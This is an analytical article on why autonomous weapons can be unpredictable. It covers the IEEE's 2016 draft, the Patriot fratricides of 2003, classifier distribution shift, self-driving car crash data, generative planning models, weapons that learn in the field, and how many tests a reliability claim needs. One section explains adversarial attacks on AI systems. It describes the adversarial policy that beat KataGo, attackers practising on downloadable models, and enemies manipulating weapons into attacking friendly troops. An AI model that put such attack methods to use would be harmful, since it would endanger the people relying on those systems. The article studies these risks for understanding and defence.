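# Unpredictability of autonomous weapons and its dependence on their design

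## The 2016 IEEE issue and the meaning of predictability

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Its predictability is how well the people responsible can foresee what it will do, and with what effects, in given conditions. Predictability matters because a commander who uses such a weapon has to judge the attack beforehand, when the target may not yet be known, and can judge little without foreseeing roughly what the weapon will hit. Engineers, military lawyers and diplomats disagree about how predictable these weapons can be, and about how much that depends on how people build and use them.

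*Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a draft on the ethics of artificial intelligence, contains an early statement of the problem. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body with more than 400,000 members, released it for public comment on 13 December 2016. Over a hundred contributors wrote it in volunteer committees, each of which listed "issues" in its own field and attached "candidate recommendations". The committee on autonomous weapons listed eleven issues, including loopholes in professional codes of conduct, covert use, accountability, proliferation and the rapid escalation of conflicts. It broadly advised engineers to accept the need for meaningful human control over weapons and to build in audit trails so that someone can be held to account.

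The committee deliberately defined autonomy narrowly, as the delegation of decisions to a machine. It compared the autonomy that worried it to the kind people already give a chess program. Nobody has worked out the right move for every position in advance, and the program will often choose differently from its owner. A weapon can have this kind of autonomy in only some functions, for instance in searching for targets but not in choosing which to attack. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2023) likewise treats autonomy as a matter of degree and warns against confusing it with intelligence. Quite simple machines can therefore be autonomous. The committee's examples of weapons already in use include Phalanx and Iron Dome. Once activated, they detect, evaluate and respond to an incoming missile or shell within seconds, which leaves their operators little to decide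 except when to switch them off.

### The text of the issue

The predictability issue has a title of two sentences. An automated weapons system, the committee wrote, "might not be predictable (depending upon its design and operational use)". The second sentence is "Learning systems compound the problem of predictable use." (In the draft's executive summary the first sentence has "AWS", for autonomous weapons systems, in place of "automated weapons system", so the committee probably meant nothing special by "automated".) Three reasons follow:

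1. Modelling and simulation may not capture every circumstance of use, or every way the weapon interacts with its situation, particularly if the weapon learns. The committee called these weapons "underconstrained cyberphysical systems", which presumably means software joined to sensors and moving parts, at work in surroundings that no specification fully pins down.
2. Adaptive systems are intrinsically unpredictable.
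3. Nobody can accurately model an adversary's systems, or how the adversary will adapt to one's own weapon.

The last two items are more closely connected than the list suggests. A colon joins them in the original, and the adversary's adaptation is the only explanation the committee gave for the unpredictability of adaptive systems. On that reading, the adaptive party is the enemy. The title, however, is about weapons that learn, and the committee addressed those only with the words "particularly learning systems" in the sentence on simulation. It asserted that learning makes the problem worse but did not explain how.

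Of the three, the point about simulation seems the strongest. A simulation contains only the situations that its builders thought of or found a way to generate, and a war will contain others. This is true even if the weapon does not learn and the opponent is not clever. The point about adversaries is true but not very specific to autonomous weapons, since no navy could fully model how an enemy would respond to its torpedoes either. The committee also went too far in concluding that the outcome is "inherently" unpredictable. A gun that fires only at fast objects inside a fixed zone will keep following that rule whatever the enemy learns about it. The gun's owners still know the rule, although the enemy may exploit it in ways that surprise them badly.

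The committee recommended that designers and users strive for predictability of the "overall user-system-environment combination". It also recommended that authorities mandate a well-informed human in the loop, a person who must approve an attack before it happens. It said this would help with "open-world models", which are models for settings where nobody can list in advance everything that may turn up.

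The first recommendation contains the most useful idea in the passage, which is that predictability depends on who uses a machine and where, as well as on the machine itself. The same weapon can be predictable over open sea and unpredictable over a town. This partly explains the title's phrase about design and operational use, though the committee did not say which designs or uses cause unpredictability. The second recommendation would make it compulsory to keep a human "in the loop", even though the committee had said three pages earlier that the term needed clarifying. It had asked for research on cases such as whether an operator's permission to fire still holds if the scene changes several minutes later, and whether that permission lets the weapon pursue the target indefinitely.

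The issue takes up about 110 words, including its title. The committee offered no measure of predictability, set no threshold for it, and did not specify who must be able to predict the weapon's behavior. Under a separate issue, it noted that no standards exist for verifying the design of autonomous weapons and recommended that stakeholders develop a comprehensive set of protocols, again without figures. The title claims only that some weapon, built and used in some way, *might* be unpredictable, which is hard to deny. A military buyer or a treaty negotiator would need to know how often and by how much.

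Elsewhere in the chapter, the committee feared that widespread adoption would produce weapons that adapt their behaviour to avoid being predictable, which would also make it harder for their own side to foresee the consequences of deploying them. Militaries have a real motive to build such weapons, since an enemy can dodge a weapon it can predict. The committee also expected autonomous weapons on opposing sides to interact in ways that are difficult to model, and compared the danger to a "flash crash", after the sudden stock market plunge of 2010. The exchange as a whole could escape everyone's control even if each weapon behaved exactly as its designers intended.

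For further reading, the committee listed a leaflet and two legal texts. The leaflet, *LAWS: Ten Problems for Global Security* (April 2015), is by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who seek limits on military robots. It argues against lethal autonomous weapons (LAWS) on grounds of international security, and the committee cited it again under escalation and human oversight. The legal texts are a 2009 article on foreseeability by D. Owens in the *Wake Forest Law Review* and a February 2016 blog post by Matt Scherer on foreseeability and commanders' responsibility for what autonomous weapons do.

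Foreseeability is a looser notion than predictability. Lawyers commonly ask whether a reasonable person could have expected harm of a certain kind, not whether anyone could have forecast the exact event. A commander who launches a weapon known to behave erratically can foresee that something may go wrong, even if nobody can tell what. So a weapon's unpredictability alone does not show that no one is answerable for it. The committee seems to have seen the connection, since it also listed Owens and another of Scherer's posts under accountability. None of the three items is an engineering study, and the technical claims in the issue have no technical source.

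### The issue after 2016

Comments on the draft came to more than two hundred pages, and a second version followed in December 2017, also for public comment. It kept the eight original subjects and added five. IEEE's *Executive Summary* of that version turns the earlier warning about predictability into a goal. One of the seven ethical dimensions it lists for autonomous weapons is to achieve behaviour that is "predictable to their operators". This specifies who must be able to predict the behaviour, which the 2016 text had left open. It also fits the military motive mentioned above, because a weapon can be opaque to the enemy and predictable to its crew. The 2016 text treated learning systems as making the problem worse, whereas the 2017 summary includes them as systems that should be able to explain their reasoning and decisions to human operators. This suggests that the committee had come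 to see them as acceptable under certain conditions.

IEEE stated in a disclaimer that this version gives the informed opinions of committee members and is neither a position of the organisation nor a standard. The goal was therefore not binding, even in its stronger form.

IEEE published the first edition proper of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019 without a chapter on weapons. The editors explained in the acknowledgements that three committees' chapters, on autonomous weapons, extended reality and the safety of artificial general intelligence, were missing "for timing reasons", and that IEEE might publish them later, there or elsewhere. The edition has eight general principles for autonomous systems of all kinds. Predictability is not one of them, but two are related to it. One is that creators and operators should provide evidence that a system is effective and fit for its purpose, and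 the other is that the basis of any particular decision should always be discoverable. The Penn GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, later described IEEE's code for autonomous weapons as still under development.

Work on weapons continued separately. A group under the IEEE Standards Association published a report in 2021 on the ethical and technical challenges of developing, using and governing autonomous weapons. A successor group drew on it for IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*, a white paper on defence applications published in October 2024. The white paper aims to identify, for each stage in a system's life, the technical considerations that legal requirements make necessary, and to establish which people are responsible. This aim is broader than predictability, but it still involves looking at people and machine together. IEEE presents the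 white paper as building on *Ethically Aligned Design* "(2019)", but the link beside that date leads to version 2, the last version to include the weapons committee's work. The 2016 issue on predictability never got beyond a draft for comment.

### Predictability, reliability, robustness and understandability

The committee had used "predictable" without defining it. Four years later, in September 2020, UNIDIR published *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, during a week of talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. UNIDIR's announcement, *Mystery Machines* (2020), says the study was needed because there was still significant ambiguity about what it means for an intelligent system to be "predictable" or "understandable", and about how to measure or enforce a suitable threshold. The missing definition in the IEEE text was therefore not just one committee's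 oversight. According to a summary of the study, *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, Holland Michel treated predictability and understandability as two notions, each with its own key factors, and asked how they are related.

Two further words need separating from these. In what follows the four have these meanings:

- Predictability is how well the people responsible can foresee what a system will do, and with what effects, in given conditions.
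- Reliability is how often a system performs its task correctly under stated conditions.
- Robustness is how well that performance holds up when conditions change or an opponent interferes.
- Understandability is how far people can grasp why a system does what it does.

Other sources use "predictability" in varying ways. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, treats predictability, understandability and reliability as dimensions of transparency, a concept that means different things in different debates.

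A weapon can be reliable without being predictable, although these are the two properties people most easily confuse. A hypothetical weapon flies over an area forty kilometres across, searches for air-defence radars and strikes the first one it finds. In trials it hits a genuine radar 97 times out of 100, so it is reliable by the definition above. But the officer who launches it cannot predict which radar it will strike, when it will strike, or whether that radar stands on an empty hilltop or beside a clinic, because these depend on what the weapon happens to encounter.

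The 3 per cent of failures add a second kind of uncertainty. If an army launches fifty of these weapons and the failures are independent of one another, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. The army can be fairly confident that at least one launch will fail but have no idea which. A higher success rate would reduce this uncertainty but not the first kind. A smaller search area would help with the first kind, because an officer who confines the same weapon, with the same software, to the empty hilltop knows more or less what will happen.

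A gun for shooting down drones might have a sensor that fails in rain. In dry weather it stops 95 per cent of attacking drones, and in rain it never fires. If 40 per cent of attacks come in rain, its overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.95, or 57 per cent, so it is unreliable. But it is fairly predictable, because its crew can look at the sky and know what to expect. They can then arrange another defence for wet days. The gun is also not robust, since an ordinary change of weather disables it.

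The crew can predict the gun's behaviour only if it has been told about the rain. The same gun would repeatedly surprise a new crew that knew only the 57 per cent figure. This is one reason to distrust a single rating for a weapon. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that people should ask whether a system is reliable for a given task when a particular user employs it, and that the answers are better suited to guiding use than to supporting general judgements about a type of weapon. This applies the IEEE committee's point about user, system and environment to reliability.

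Understanding a system can help people predict what it will do. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by Article 36, a British organisation that works on limits to weapons, argues that an opaque system is harder for its user to understand and that its outcomes are therefore harder to foresee. Article 36 would legally require autonomous weapons to be explicable, which would rule out some ways of building them. But the link between understanding and prediction is weaker than this argument may suggest. The programmers of the committee's chess program can understand every rule in it and still be unable to name its next move without running it. A crew may not know why a sensor fails in rain and yet predict the failure well from experience, at least while conditions stay like those in which they gained that experience.

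## Why a weapon with fixed software can still surprise its users

The IEEE committee wrote that learning systems "compound" the problem of predictable use, which implies that some of the problem exists without learning. Most weapons have fixed software, which developers finish before the weapon enters service and which does not change during use. How such a weapon can still surprise its crew depends on whether the software consists of written rules, a frozen image classifier (a trained model that sorts images into categories and no longer changes) or a generative model that composes plans.

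The vast majority of the AI in today's weapons is still rule-based, according to *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026). Mary Cummings is a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University.

### Written rules and the Patriot incidents of 2003

A rule-based weapon measures properties of an object, such as its speed, height and course. Its software labels the object by comparing these measurements with limits that engineers wrote. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) calls such systems generally transparent because people can read their rules. The weapon can still surprise its users when something the engineers did not have in mind fits the limits.

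This happened twice to the Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile, during the invasion of Iraq. Its task there was to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Patriot's computer classifies whatever the radar tracks and, as MIT Technology Review describes, displays its conclusions as icons on a screen, so the crew doesn't see the aircraft itself.

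In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the inquiry, the battery's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria were very broad because engineers had drawn them up to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, sent the IFF query, got no reply and fired.

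The board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. If the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board listed many contributory factors, but a malfunction of the Patriot's computer was not among them. It did list the classification criteria, which it thought should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

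The American account focused more on the aircraft. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules. That explanation seems too narrow. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that the encrypted IFF mode had also performed poorly in many training exercises, so the military had reason to plan for aircraft that failed to answer.

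On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also identified the jet as a missile. With each report, the crews at the other sites became more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. The published findings did not explain the misclassification, but the two batteries presumably applied much the same criteria to the same aircraft. If so, their agreement was weak evidence that either was right.

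Patriot's error rate in the Iraq war depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per sortie. Hawley (2007) reports for the Army Research Laboratory, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, that US Patriot units made eleven engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The error rate was therefore 18 per cent per engagement, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so a Patriot shot down an aircraft on roughly one sortie in 20,000. The Defense Science Board explained that the largely automatic operating protocol suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. With so many aircraft in view, even a very rare misclassification was likely to occur at least once.

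People approved both launches, so neither was strictly an attack by an autonomous weapon system. But an autonomous weapon with the same criteria would have fired at the same tracks, without the minute's delay.

Hawley found that a series of operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and crew training did not cover it, instead teaching soldiers to react quickly and trust the system. By the definition used here, the weapon was unpredictable to its crews, although its testers could have warned them. Developers can at least repair faulty rules once someone has found the fault. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists software changes for better classification among the improvements made after the war.

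### A frozen classifier and distribution shift

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. It passes them through many layers of arithmetic, using weights fitted to labelled examples during training, and produces a score for each category, such as 0.93 for "tank". The weapon treats the object as a target if the score exceeds a threshold. A frozen model's weights do not change, so an identical picture should get an identical score. But no engineer specified what a tank looks like, and nobody can tell from the millions of weights which pictures will score above the threshold. The crew of the gun that fails in rain knew when to expect trouble, but Wood and Rebera point out that users may be unable to restrict a weapon to safe conditions when they do not know which mistakes are possible.

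The classifier's accuracy holds for pictures like those in its training and tests. A difference between those and the situations it meets in use is a distribution shift. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier errs on 1 per cent of familiar scenes and 30 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If 95 per cent of scenes are familiar, its overall error rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%.

Then the army moves to another region, or winter comes, and only 60 per cent of scenes are familiar:

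0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 30% = 12.6%.

Errors have become five times as common, although nobody has changed the software. Even in the original mix of scenes, the few unfamiliar ones cause about 60 per cent of all errors.

Someone who knew the error rates for familiar and unfamiliar scenes, and the mix of the two, could predict the average error rate quite well. But the 30 per cent rate for unfamiliar scenes is hard to measure because testers have few of them, and the mix depends on where the war is fought. The average may also not match the error rate on any actual day. Fog or snow affects every picture taken in it, so a unit might have 1 per cent errors for weeks and then 30 per cent one morning.

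People are also poor judges of what counts as unfamiliar. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that performance can fall rapidly after changes that a person would expect to be irrelevant. Its example is a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning to the European results could make it worse in the tropics, even though its training covered them. Conditions can also change after training, and a frozen model cannot adapt to them. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) mentions new uniforms, which would make soldiers harder to recognise for a classifier that nobody has retrained.

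Some errors become apparent before a weapon is used. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article on a later UNIDIR report by Holland Michel, describes a company's demonstration in October 2020 of software for telling military from civilian vehicles. In the demonstration video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Soldiers who know of such an error can watch for it, but if it never appeared in testing, they have no reason to doubt the weapon until after it has fired.

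The best-known military case is a US Air Force trial that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021, reported by the news site Defense One in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target-recognition program did well on data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson, who blamed the training data, said the program was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90 per cent.

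The 90 per cent was a confidence figure, not an earlier success rate. The 25 per cent was Simpson's rough spoken estimate, and he didn't say how many images were tested or what counted as a correct answer. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show which change caused the poor result. Military Times has since written that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Simpson spoke only of data from a second sensor in a test.

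The trial is therefore poor evidence of how accurate military classifiers are, especially five years later, but it is better evidence that their confidence scores can be unreliable. A classifier computes its confidence from the same weights as its label, and on unfamiliar data both can be wrong at once. Requiring high confidence before firing would have given little protection in this trial.

### The evidence from self-driving cars

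Militaries rarely publish their failures, but companies that run self-driving cars on American public roads must report crashes to a federal regulator. Cummings uses those reports as evidence in an argument about weapons. She divides the 2023 California crashes into four categories and says which of them developers had anticipated.

| Category | Share of crashes | Anticipated by developers |
|---|---|---|
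| Possible false detections | 50% | No |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | No |
| Missed detections | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistakes | 7% | Yes |

On her account, then, 83 per cent of the crashes were of kinds that were discovered only on real roads. In a false detection, the car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist, and the driver behind runs into the car. Her example of an unexpected action is an accident in San Francisco in late 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her, failed to detect her underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

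The largest category is somewhat doubtful. Cummings herself calls these false detections "possible", and their cause is unknown. Her main evidence is that other vehicles hit the self-driving cars from behind in half of their crashes, compared with about 30 per cent for human drivers. In some of those collisions, the self-driving car probably had good reason to stop.

Her percentages are also shares of crashes, so they don't measure how often the cars crash. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, a reduction of 82 per cent. This implies about 185 actual injury crashes. For crashes causing serious injuries or worse, it reports a reduction of 95 per cent. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes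 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects to these comparisons because crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Cummings adds that every company relies on remote staff to help its cars, so the figures reflect cars and people together. Still, the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less seems fairly strong. It does not contradict Cummings's main point, because the cars can be reliable on average and still fail in ways their makers did not foresee.

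The analogy with weapons holds for perception, since a weapon with a trained classifier also has to interpret a changing scene from sensor data. It is weaker for how often each type of error occurs. A car can usually brake when a detection is uncertain, so its designers may accept many false alarms to avoid hitting someone. The cautious response for a weapon is to hold fire, so its designers could set the threshold to make false detections rare and missed targets common. Half of these crashes involved false detections, but that is not a reason to expect the same proportion among a weapon's errors.

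In other respects, weapons are at a disadvantage compared with self-driving cars. As Quartz (2026) notes, Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, which keeps the share of unfamiliar scenes low. An army usually cannot map a battlefield so thoroughly, and its opponents will search for weaknesses. Car companies can also collect more pictures of whatever confuses their software, whereas militaries, according to the Defense One article on the Air Force trial, may have many images of one type, such as overhead views, and very few of any other.

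### A generative model that plans

A generative model used for military planning takes in text and often images, such as orders, reports and maps. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it, and repeats until the plan is complete. If the model is part of an agent, other software then carries the plan out. A generative model can produce a sequence of steps that nobody had thought of, whereas a classifier can only choose among the labels its developers gave it. In a US Air Force exercise covered by Breaking Defense, human staff took about 16 minutes to draw up three plans for striking a set of targets. AI tools drew up ten in about eight seconds, but some of them would not have worked.

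Cummings considers generative models highly unsuitable for weapons. Much of her evidence comes from tests of GPT-4 and other models of its time, which current models have long overtaken, but a newer test of far more capable models gives her view some support. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants.

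Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. These results matter for any weapon that would rely on such a model to interpret pictures. But the scores are not failure rates for a weapon, because Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one model had already got wrong, and they tested general-purpose models rather than targeting systems.

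Consistency scores like these combine two separate problems. One is randomness of output: most generative models pick each piece of text by a weighted random draw, so the same input can lead to different plans. A model can also be sensitive to small changes in its input, so that two reports of the same convoy in slightly different words lead to different plans even without a random draw.

Suppose a test groups questions into families of four variants and asks each variant once. A model with a random 3 per cent chance of error on every answer gets all four variants right in 88.5 per cent of families (0.97⁴). A second model never varies between runs, and in 12 per cent of families it always fails on one particular variant. It also averages 97 per cent, and it gets all four right in 88 per cent of families. The two models score almost the same, but testers who repeat the questions can find out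 which variants the second model fails on, while for the first they learn only how often it fails.

Running a model repeatedly on the same task isolates the randomness in its behaviour. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) ran twelve models three times each on 73 aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit. In 31 per cent of the pairings of model and task, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. When a model left out a necessary step, it had often carried out that step in another run. Stronger models vary less. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of how well models diagnose the causes of faults, one model solved about a third of cases in some runs but not all, and with a stronger model this share fell to 7 or 8 per cent. Some variation remains, however. On business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58 per cent of single attempts, but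 it succeeded all twenty times on only 47 per cent of tasks.

*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research from 2023 and 2024 which found that models were very sensitive to subtle rewordings that keep the same meaning.

Engineers can largely remove the randomness by having the model always take the most probable continuation. Written rules give the same output for the same input, and a frozen classifier ordinarily does too. This consistency helps investigators after an accident, because they can replay the input and reproduce the error. It helps a commander much less beforehand, because the commander does not know exactly what input the weapon will receive. Cummings therefore goes too far in equating this consistency with complete predictability.

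## Learning in the field, adapting opponents and the limits of testing

A frozen model can surprise its users, but at least it stays the same. A weapon that learns in the field loses this advantage because it changes its own model during use without new approval.

### How a weapon changes after approval

A trained model that learns in use repeats a short cycle. It takes in a scene and produces an output, such as a score for "tank". Some signal then indicates how wrong the output was. The software works out how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced it:

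new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the error)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The weapon meets the next scene with the new weights.

When a weapon learns in the field, its model's weights change from those the testers measured. A single update usually makes a negligible difference, but after thousands of updates the weapon may behave quite differently, including in scenes unlike those it learned from. The model uses the same weights for every scene, so an adjustment that helps it recognise vehicles in snow can make it worse at recognising them in sand. Engineers call the severe form of this "catastrophic forgetting".

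The error signal is another weakness. People label the examples during development, but in combat there is often nobody to label them, and the weapon may never get information about what it hit. A hypothetical gun fires at anything its software scores above 0.90 as a drone. A drone that gets through causes an explosion, so the software registers a miss and lowers the threshold by 0.005, but it registers no mistake when the gun shoots a bird. After 40 missed drones, the threshold is down to 0.70. Each adjustment was small and sensible, but all of them lowered the threshold, and the testers who counted false alarms at 0.90 have no figures for 0.70. The enemy also has some influence over this process because it controls part of what the gun encounters.

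Copies of the gun will also come to behave differently, because each learns from its own engagements. A crew that knows one gun well may then misjudge how another will behave. After an accident, investigators can reproduce the error only if the gun stored the settings it had when the accident happened.

Periodic retraining uses the same arithmetic as learning in the field, but developers do it away from the battlefield. They collect data from the field, train a new version, freeze it, test it and install it once someone has approved it, so the weapon in use always runs a tested version. However, if the enemy changes uniforms, the old version stays in service until the next one is ready. An army under pressure will want to shorten that delay, and if it does so by reducing the tests to a formality, retraining loses most of its advantage over learning in the field.

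An agent built on a generative model can write notes to itself and read them later while its weights stay frozen. This is not learning in the field as defined here, because the model does not change, but the agent's behaviour can still move away from what testers saw. A sensible approval of such an agent would have to cover the notes as well as the weights.

### The dispute over definitions

People disagree about whether weapons that learn in the field are the main problem or a special case, and the disagreement is partly about definitions. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the ethicists Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can, at a minimum, change its internal states to achieve a goal without another agent's direct intervention. They add that it "may also" have some ability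 to change its transition rules, which govern how it moves from one state to another.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in a 3 November draft of *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object to including learning in the definition because a definition should not settle later debates in advance. They argue that systems that learn in real time almost certainly cannot go through the testing that militaries must complete before fielding a weapon. A definition that requires learning would therefore make every autonomous weapon unlawful from the start, and the only reasonable conclusion would be a complete ban. They prefer a broad base definition, close to the one used here, to which people can add terms for particular features, such as learning in the field. They think weapons that learn in the field would probably be illegal and worth banning pre-emptively.

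The general point about neutral definitions seems right, but it applies only loosely to Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, which requires changes of internal state and allows, but does not require, changes of rules. Almost any guided weapon changes its internal states. An interceptor's computer, for example, has to keep revising its estimate of where the incoming missile is. Lundgren and Wood nonetheless call it "fundamentally illegal" to deploy a system that can change its states and potentially its programming. Taken literally, this might make it illegal to deploy Phalanx.

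American policy draws the distinction more usefully. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, calls a system's status at a given moment its "operating state" and its ability to pass from one state to another its "state transition matrix". Testers are to examine each new or revised state, and a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. The Pentagon therefore assumes that weapons change state and is more concerned when the pattern of changes is new. Lundgren and Wood make a stronger point when they observe that Taddeo and Blanchard's later papers criticise autonomous weapons in ways that assume learning in the field.

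Their claim about testing is also less certain for simple systems than for complex ones. If engineers let the hypothetical gun move its threshold only between 0.85 and 0.95, testers can try the whole range before approval. Testers can't do anything similar for a model with millions of adjustable weights, so the claim looks strong there. Engineers can still put fixed limits around a learning model, such as a boundary outside which the weapon cannot fire, and test those limits separately.

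Both sides regard learning in the field as dangerous, so it matters how common it is. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a fielded weapon that rewrites its own model in combat. Lundgren and Wood note that anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and landmines have counted as autonomous under the broad definition for decades, and none of these needs to learn. According to Cummings, most AI in today's weapons consists of written rules.

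Because of secrecy, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that senior American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed lethal autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through its review. But the publicly known failures, such as those of the Patriot, involved weapons that did not learn, so a policy aimed only at weapons that learn would not have covered them.

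### Opponents who adapt

The IEEE committee put adaptive systems and adversaries under one heading, but an adapting enemy is also a problem for frozen models. A frozen model may even be an easier target, because any flaw the enemy finds will remain.

The clearest published demonstration comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, had trained on millions of games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues left KataGo unchanged and trained a second program solely to beat it. During training, the second program could query KataGo's network as often as needed. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

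Human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program, but it beat KataGo by steering the game towards an unusual ring-shaped arrangement of stones that KataGo misjudged until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without a computer's help.

Attempts to defend against these attacks have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences: extra training on hand-built positions like those used in the known attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat all three, winning 91, 81 and 78 per cent of games respectively. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, so the defenders failed to remove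 a weakness even though they knew roughly where it lay.

These results show that a weapon can be highly reliable without being robust. Suppose its classifier fails on one ordinary scene in a million, an error rate any buyer would accept. An enemy who discovers that scene and can recreate it at will may push the error rate in actual encounters close to 100 per cent, because the weapon no longer meets the ordinary mix of scenes to which the original rate applies.

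The comparison with war has limits. The Go researchers had unlimited access to an exact copy of their target, and both players could see the whole board. An enemy usually has far fewer attempts and has to work with mud, smoke and moving vehicles. The attack also won only a few per cent of games when the program used it unchanged against two other strong Go programs. Keeping a weapon's model secret therefore gives some protection, though an enemy may capture a weapon and study it.

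Using commercial AI in weapons could weaken that protection. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI. If a weapon's model is based on one that anyone can download, an enemy can practise on the public version. It is still unclear how well this practice would carry over to the military version.

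An enemy may also try to make a weapon attack the wrong targets. In a letter to the defence secretary on 12 June 2026, the American senator Ruben Gallego raised the possibility that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into harming friendly troops or civilians. An ally might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego (2026) cited no case of such manipulation. An enemy who achieved it would be able to predict the weapon's behaviour better than its owners could.

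### How many tests a claim needs

Even without an enemy, testing supports only modest claims about rare failures. Suppose a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

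For a failure rate of 1 per cent, this gives 298.07, which rounds up to 299. A run of 299 successes supports the claim that the true rate is below 1 per cent, because such a run would happen at most one time in twenty if the rate were 1 per cent or more.

| Claim: the failure rate is below | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below 1 per cent if it passes every one of 299 trials, which take a month at ten a day. The same claim for a rate of 0.01 per cent requires 29,956 trials, which take more than eight years. The number of trials is roughly three divided by the failure rate. If testers plan to tolerate one failure, the 1 per cent claim requires 473 trials.

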